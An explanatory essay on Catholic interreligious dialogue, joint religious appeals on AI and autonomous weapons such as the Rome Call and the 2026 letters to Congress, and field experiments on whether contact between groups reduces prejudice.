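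In Abu Dhabi in February 2019, Francis and Ahmed el-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar in Cairo, signed a document on human fraternity that declared that religions must never incite war. Their host, the United Arab Emirates, was fighting in Yemen at the time.

The Vatican's September 2026 note marking sixty years of *Nostra Aetate* adds a condition for dialogue, arguing that respect for another religion can't be sincere without respect for its followers' freedom. It says Christians should have the same freedom where they are a minority. The note also calls it an "abiding challenge" for Catholics to be both faithful to their own identity and sincerely open to others.

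### Does dialogue weaken the Church's mission?

Some Catholics think Assisi and Abu Dhabi went too far. They argue that if Jesus is the only saviour, a pope who prays beside a Buddhist monk suggests that it doesn't much matter which religion people follow. The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre was appalled by Assisi, and in 1988 he consecrated four bishops without the pope's permission. The Abu Dhabi document caused a similar dispute because it said that God wills the diversity of religions. Francis later accepted a bishop's suggestion that this meant only that God permits it.

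Leo's answer follows John Paul II, who called dialogue part of the Church's mission. On this view, a Catholic who talks with a Muslim is bearing witness to Christ and needn't hide any belief to do so. On 28 November, Leo told a conference on Augustine that seeking truth and professing a faith are "never occasions for hatred", according to Catholic Culture's *‘Seek the good and the truth that unite us’*. This is historically untrue, so he presumably meant that they never should be.

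Calling dialogue an expression of evangelization may reassure Catholics more than the people they talk to. A rabbi who hears this may reasonably wonder whether the Church is trying to convert him. In 1964 the American rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik advised Orthodox Jews to work with Christians on social problems but not to debate doctrine. Religious leaders have mostly followed that approach on AI.

### What religious leaders have jointly asked for on AI

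The Rome Call for AI Ethics, the Vatican's main joint project on AI, does not address weapons. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched it on 28 February 2020, and the first signatories included the president of Microsoft, an IBM executive and an Italian minister. Its text, reprinted in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A targeting system could be explainable, reliable and secure and still help an army fight an unjust war. The principle closest to Leo's demands is responsibility, which means someone must always answer for what a machine does.

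In July 2024 the academy and its Jewish, Muslim and Japanese partners took the Call to Hiroshima. More than 150 people attended, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), and the 16 new signatories included Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders. Francis (2024), in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In their own, vaguer Hiroshima Appeal, the organisers asked people to use AI only for good and called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, which no government heeded.

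The press office argued that the Call represents most people in the world, because 85% of the world's population identifies with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed it. That doesn't follow, since most believers have probably never heard of the document. Getting Jewish and Muslim representatives to meet during the war in Gaza was still an achievement. Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped to organise the event, said that if religions sat down to discuss theology "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could meet to do something for humanity, according to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024).

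Smaller groups have made more specific demands. Ekklesia (2021) reported that in February 2021 the World Council of Churches, the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai International and a Californian branch of the Catholic group Pax Christi called for an "urgent and firm rejection" of fully autonomous weapons. Two years later, 15 organisations endorsed the World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023). They wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. This is close to the Holy See's position.

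Support was narrow. Six of the 15 endorsers were from New Zealand, and several were secular campaign groups. That same month, Russia led the opposition that stopped government experts in Geneva from agreeing on binding controls, according to Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023). The Russian Orthodox Church belonged to the World Council of Churches at the time, so the council's signature evidently didn't mean its members would press their own governments.

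The Iran war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted more appeals in 2026. Twenty American religious figures sent Congress a letter on 17 April, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included six rabbis, a Catholic monsignor and members of Mormon and Buddhist organisations, but nobody signed as the head of a large church. They asked for a law requiring a person to examine each AI-recommended target, confirm that striking it is lawful and authorise the strike, with exceptions for emergencies and missile defence.

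Congress has so far taken only partial steps. In June a Senate committee approved rules that would require that human operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the military keeps records of how the systems select targets. The Arms Control Association notes that in the same text the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. In July three members of the House introduced a separate bill with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The letter may have helped, but Congress was already reacting to the Anthropic dispute.

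El Pregonero's *Se firma declaración conjunta contra el uso de la IA en guerra* (2026) reports that in June the World Council of Churches joined more than 200 organisations and individuals in asking companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain". ICN's *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* reports that the statement also covers decision-support systems. This goes further than Leo, who would allow such systems under human control. The statement was timed for a UN meeting in Geneva on military AI.

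The Nobel laureates and other experts who met at the Vatican in July issued a declaration asking for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). The word "reckless" leaves much room for interpretation, because no government is likely to consider its own integration reckless.

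### Football in Iraq

The best-known test of contact between Christians and Muslims after a war is Salma Mousa's "Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq" (2020). Mousa, a political scientist, worked with amateur teams of Christian men displaced by Islamic State. She randomly assigned each team either a few extra Christian players or a few extra Muslim players. The teams then played in a two-month league.

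Christians who had Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. They were 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. These effects are large, and changes in behavior are more convincing evidence than what people tell researchers.

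The effects were much weaker away from football. Mousa gave players vouchers for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, and invited them to a mixed social event. Having Muslim teammates made little difference to whether they went to either. It also had no consistent effect on what Christians thought of Muslims in general. Christian players seem to have learned to trust Muslim footballers without concluding much about Muslims in Mosul, where they might have had good reason to feel unsafe. The study can't show how contact affected Muslim players, because they all played on mixed teams.

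### Do the gains last and spread?

Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the stronger evidence in "The contact hypothesis re-evaluated" (2019). They found 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact with another group and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations. If prejudice has a bell-shaped distribution, that would make a typical person less prejudiced than about 65% of those without contact. The effects were substantially weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies tested whether contact reduces such prejudice in people over 25, a group that includes nearly all generals and ministers.

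In 2021 Paluck and other colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice by any method. About three quarters tested brief, inexpensive interventions, often a few minutes long. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, which usually means that some small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, so the average published effect is probably too high.

Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) enrolled young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, Nigeria, in a 16-week computer course, with some classes mixed and others of one religion. Prejudice didn't change. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes when they shared out money in a game. But comparison with men who had taken no course suggested that the single-religion classes had increased discrimination, rather than the mixed classes reducing it. This may matter for religious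 schools and youth groups, most of which bring together believers of one faith.

A later Nigerian trial gave more encouraging evidence on whether the benefits of contact can spread. Christopher Grady and colleagues (2023) worked with farmers and herders in communities where the two groups were in conflict. Mixed committees received money to build things both groups could use. Trust improved, somewhat even among people who had not taken part. Unlike a football league, the committees dealt with some of the problems the groups were fighting about.

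Schools can also change behaviour. Sule Alan and colleagues (2021) tested a year-long course in seeing things from another person's point of view, with about 6,500 children in 80 Turkish primary schools that had taken in Syrian refugees. It reduced violence among pupils and increased friendships between Turkish and Syrian children. In Sri Lanka, Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) found that a year after a four-day peace workshop, young people who had attended still had more empathy for the other ethnic groups than those who hadn't, and gave more money to help poor children from those groups. Attendance wasn't properly randomised, so the people who attended may have been kinder to begin with. Full-scale war resumed in Sri Lanka the next year, which shows how little a workshop of that size can do about a war but isn't evidence that it failed to change attitudes.

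### Can clergy change minds?

Dialogue meetings reach few people, whereas sermons and broadcasts reach many. If a contact programme reached 500,000 voters and changed one mind in ten, it would change 50,000 minds. A sermon that reached ten million and changed only one mind in 50 would change 200,000. Leo therefore has a practical reason for telling the dicastery that dialogue can't be left to specialists.

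Graeme Blair and colleagues (2021) tested such a message in Maiduguri, the Nigerian city where the armed group Boko Haram began. Some people heard a radio recording in which a religious leader forgave repentant fighters and asked his followers to do the same. Others heard an unrelated message. Those who heard the religious leader were 8 to 10 percentage points more willing to accept a former fighter back into the community, and they also thought their neighbours would be more willing. The researchers questioned people straight after the recording, so the effect may not have lasted.

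People's beliefs about what their neighbours think may matter as much as their private opinions. In Rwanda, Paluck (2009) had some communities listen for a year to a radio drama about reconciliation, while others heard one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought was normal, including whether people should speak up when they disagree, but did little to change their personal beliefs. This suggests that religious education could restrain violence by making people more willing to object, even without the deep change of heart that Leo asks for.

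The closest evidence on attitudes to weapons comes from the United States. In May 1983 the Catholic bishops published *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter that criticised the nuclear arms race. The priest and sociologist Andrew Greeley compared surveys from before and after the letter. The share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from about a third to more than half within a year, while the share of Protestants stayed at about a third. The political scientist Kenneth Wald later questioned how large and lasting the effect was. US military spending kept rising for several years.

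### What the public thinks of autonomous weapons

The broadest survey is almost six years old. Around the start of 2021, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about lethal autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Overall, 61% of people opposed the weapons and 21% supported them. Majorities opposed them in the United States (55%), Russia (58%) and China (53%), although people in Russia and China may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

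Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* reports a more recent American poll, from March 2026, in which 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. This figure is higher than the earlier one, but the statement is weaker, since the Pentagon could agree with it under its existing policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such rules.

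Opposition also depends on what people believe about the weapons. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were less opposed when he told them that autonomous weapons would protect US troops better than the alternatives. In "Algorithmic Aversion?" (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity mattered. Many people who now agree with Leo might therefore change their minds if the weapons made fewer mistakes, though his objection would remain.

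### From a changed attitude to a changed weapon

For dialogue or education to affect weapons policy, several things have to happen, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People in a programme treat the other group better | Many randomised trials, mostly with modest gains |
| The change reaches people outside the programme | A few trials, with mixed results |
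| People who fear the other group less also oppose a war or a weapon | Almost none |
| Politicians follow voters | Good studies, mostly of issues that voters care about |
| Rival governments agree on limits | Case histories only |

People may come to like another group and still support military spending. An Iraqi Christian may like his Muslim teammates and still want his government to buy armed drones against Islamic State. A mother who hates no one may want autonomous weapons because she loves her son in the infantry. Studies of contact between groups rarely ask about defence policy, so nobody knows how often warmer feelings towards a group lead people to want fewer weapons.

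Politicians respond to voters. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more reliably when the change in opinion was large. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) described an imaginary crisis to members of Israel's parliament and varied what the public wanted in it. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. But although voters notice a war, few know the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, so religious groups could probably achieve more by making people care about the issue than by persuading the minority who disagree.

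A government that follows its voters still has to deal with governments that don't follow theirs. In Geneva in November, the consensus rule let any state block a negotiating mandate. According to Løvold, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blamed that rule for "an empty agreement". More opposition to the weapons in Austria or Ireland, whose governments already want a treaty, would not have changed the result.

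Religious mediators have sometimes helped negotiators directly. The Catholic community of Sant'Egidio hosted talks in Rome for more than two years between Mozambique's government and the Renamo rebels. The two sides signed a peace agreement there in October 1992, ending a war that had killed perhaps a million people. Sant'Egidio knew people on both sides, had no army or money to pressure them with, and helped them trust each other enough to stop fighting. They also had other reasons to stop, because the Cold War had ended, drought had made it hard to feed fighters, and foreign governments paid to turn Renamo into a political party.
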